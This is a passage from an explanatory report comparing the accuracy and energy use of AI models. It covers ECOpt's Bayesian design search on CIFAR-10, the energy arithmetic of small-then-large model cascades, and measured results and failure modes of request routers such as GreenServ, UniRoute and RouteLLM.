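Phi-4 got four fewer questions right than the largest model on a climate report and two fewer on a health report. Over all 180 questions, Phi-4 scored 67% and the largest model scored 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the nine models reached 80% on the World Bank questions, so a user who needed that accuracy would have to reject them all, however little energy they used.

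### Searching for a design when you train the model yourself

Someone who trains a model can also choose its design, such as the number of layers. ECOpt, a free program by Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues, looks for designs that are accurate and use little energy at inference.

ECOpt begins by training and measuring a few designs spread across the allowed range. It uses the results to build two statistical models, one for accuracy and one for energy efficiency. Each model predicts the result for an untested design and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. ECOpt then picks the design with the largest expected improvement to the frontier, trains and measures it, updates the predictions and repeats. This method, called Bayesian optimisation, needs far fewer trials than testing every design.

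Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues tested ECOpt on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. It could choose from 7,680 designs of a small image classifier. ECOpt trained 200 of them in 61 minutes, and seven of those formed the frontier. The most accurate of the seven labelled 76.09% of the photographs correctly and processed 20.12 images per joule. The most efficient processed 22.84 images per joule but was only 47.17% accurate.

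The choice is easy here, because going from the most accurate model on the frontier to the one that uses the least energy saves 12% of the energy but loses 29 points of accuracy. Network design had little effect on energy use, probably because these small networks left most of the A100 idle. Parameter count did not help predict energy use either (the correlation was −0.12).

An earlier random search on similar networks took three days and reached 71.17%. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues credit the guided search for the speedup, but the earlier search ran on a much older chip, so some of the speedup comes from hardware.

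They also report that all seven designs improve on the best published combinations of accuracy and energy for CIFAR-10. Their best design makes nearly six times as many mistakes as the rival they name, which is 95.80% accurate. The design counts as an improvement because its theoretical energy use is lower, at 0.39 mJ per image against the rival's 0.49 mJ. Its measured energy use was about 50 mJ, over 100 times the theoretical figure.

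The search also uses energy, mostly to train the candidates. The experiments used 10.61 kWh in total. The CIFAR-10 search ran for about an hour on components with a combined rating of 874 W, so it used at most about 0.9 kWh. If the chosen design saves 0.005 J per image, a tenth of what these networks use, it takes about 640 million images to save the energy the search used.

A search over batch sizes saved more energy than it used much sooner. The search used 18.61 Wh to find the best batch size for Gemma 3. That batch size saved 13.95 J per token compared with running one request at a time, so the savings matched the energy used by the search after 4,802 tokens. An operator who would have used large batches anyway gains less. Compared with a batch size that gives 2.5 tokens per joule, the best one gives 2.67, and the savings match the search energy after about 2.6 million tokens.

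### Cascades: trying a small model first

Using one large model for every request wastes energy on the easy ones. A cascade sends each request to a small model first and passes it to a larger one if the small model's answer looks unreliable.

Let S be the small model's energy per request, L the large model's, and f the share of requests passed on. Then

energy per request = S + f × L

A cascade sends each request to a small model first and passes some on to a large one. It uses less energy than the large model alone if the fraction of requests passed on is less than 1 − S/L, where S and L are the energy the small and large models use per request. With Qwen 2.5 7B first and DeepSeek-R1 8B second, S/L is 0.07, so the cascade saves energy if it passes on less than 93% of requests. With DeepSeek-R1 8B first and the 32-billion-parameter version second, it saves energy only if it passes on less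 than 19%.

If a check caught every wrong answer from Qwen 7B and accepted every right one, the cascade would send 36% of requests on to DeepSeek-R1 8B. It would use 282 + 0.36 × 4,128 = 1,768 J, 57% less than DeepSeek-R1 8B alone, and get at least as many answers right.

Real checks make mistakes. If the check misses a fifth of the wrong answers and rejects a fifth of the right ones, the energy rises to about 2,000 J, and 7% of all requests get a wrong answer without going to the larger model. The check itself can also use a lot of energy. One common method is to run the small model several times and accept the answer if most of the replies agree. Five replies from Qwen take 1,408 J, which cuts the saving from 57% to 30% even if the check makes no mistakes.

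Running a small model first and a large one only when needed (a cascade) saves less on hard tasks. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that small models often fail on complex tasks, and each failure triggers a full run of the large model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, Qwen 7B was right only 26% of the time, so a cascade with a perfect check of its answers would save 19%.

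Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades built from a pool of eight models. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best choice of a single model, depending on the benchmark. In simulations, using more than two models helped on four of five benchmarks, but only when the confidence score clearly separated the current model's right answers from its wrong ones. Bouchard optimised the cascades for cost, not for measured energy use.

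*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* reports that the best "small" model for a cascade was Llama 3.1 405B, because it was good at judging its own answers. The large model, Qwen3 235B, has only 22 billion active parameters, so the "small" model probably used more energy. In the same study, the large model alone generally did better than a cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10.

Cruciani and Verdecchia, in *Choosing to Be Green*, measured a cascade on 8 × 8 pictures of handwritten digits. A simple decision tree answered first and passed the cases it was unsure about to a neural network. The tree handled 65% of the pictures itself, so the formula predicts an energy saving of about 65%. The measured saving was 21%, and accuracy fell from 98% to 92%. The saving was probably smaller because the network takes nearly as long to start up for a third of the pictures as for all of them. The test is tiny,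 but the same thing can happen on a server when a cascade leaves the large model with small batches.

Cruciani and Verdecchia also warn about the energy needed to load models. Keeping both models loaded avoids this but may require a second chip. An idle H100 with a program loaded uses about 10.5 million J a day. The perfect cascade above saves 2,360 J per request, so it would take about 4,500 requests a day to offset the second chip's idle energy use. Models small enough to share one chip avoid the problem.

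### Routers: picking a model for each request

A router picks a model before any model has answered, so each request needs only one answer.

*GreenServ* (Ziller, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that chooses a model for each request based on the request's task type, topic and reading difficulty. The router learns from a reward that combines accuracy and measured GPU energy in a weighted score. In a test on 2,500 requests with 16 models, it used 31% less energy than picking models at random. It used 77% less energy than always using the most accurate model, but was 10–12% less accurate. Always using the largest model was less accurate than picking at random.

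The router added about 8 milliseconds per request, compared with typical answer times of 36 to 200 milliseconds. Task type was the only one of the three features that helped much. The test ran one request at a time and did not count the energy used to load models. The router also needs feedback on whether each answer was right, which many services never get.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a router that sends requests to a local model when it can handle them and to a data centre otherwise. The router cut energy use by 60–80%, and one that chose correctly 80% of the time achieved about 80% of the saving of a perfect router.

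Real routers did much worse in tests by Siddiqui and colleagues, who trained a small language model to choose among the nine models in the first table and compared it with several existing methods. The last column shows the result of sending randomly chosen requests to DeepSeek-R1 8B and the rest to Qwen 7B, with the split set to use the same energy.

| Method | Accuracy | Energy per answer | Coin toss at the same energy |
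|---|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0% | 282 J | – |
| Siddiqui and colleagues' router | 60.9% | 1,692 J | 69.5% |
| UniRoute | 61.8% | 2,192 J | 71.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.0% | 3,698 J | 77.4% |
| Always DeepSeek-R1 8B | 79.1% | 4,128 J | – |
| RouteLLM | 72.1% | 4,959 J | – |

Siddiqui and colleagues stress that their router uses 23% less energy than UniRoute at similar accuracy, but Qwen 7B alone was more accurate than either and used a sixth of their router's energy. They point out that Qwen 7B does badly on BIG-Bench Hard, where their router scored 52%, and that its average doesn't show this weakness. Only the nearest-neighbour method, which looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, outperformed choosing a model at random.

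### How routers fail

The router UniRoute estimated the difficulty of requests poorly. It sent most of the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles to low-energy models and got 19% right, whereas DeepSeek-R1 8B would have got 70%. On the MMLU knowledge test, it scored 58% using about 2,800 J per answer, while Qwen 7B scored 59% using 220 J.

RouteLLM routed requests to either a weak model or a strong one, and Siddiqui and colleagues used the largest model as the strong one. Most requests went to that model, although DeepSeek-R1 8B was more accurate overall and used less energy.

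Training a router can also go wrong. One version of Siddiqui and colleagues' router sent every question to Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than Qwen 7B on both measures. Another relied too much on the smallest model and scored 38% on school mathematics problems, compared with 84% for Qwen 7B.

The table doesn't include the router's own energy use. The trained version used about 30 J per decision in one session and a few hundred in another. An early version that wrote out its reasons used around 500 J, more than Qwen 7B uses for a whole answer. Preparing the training data by running all nine models on 2,050 questions used about 10.7 kWh, while training the router used 0.3–0.4 kWh. The nearest-neighbour method saves 430 J per request compared with DeepSeek-R1 8B, so it would take about 90,000 requests to offset the energy used to prepare the data it relies on.

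A fixed rule based on task type would have done better than most of these routers. Sending only the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 8B and everything else to Qwen 7B gives 70.9% accuracy at about 816 J per answer. The training questions already showed that Qwen 7B was weak on those puzzles, so the rule could have been chosen without the test results. Real requests aren't labeled by benchmark, but in many businesses the form or program that sends a request already identifies the task.
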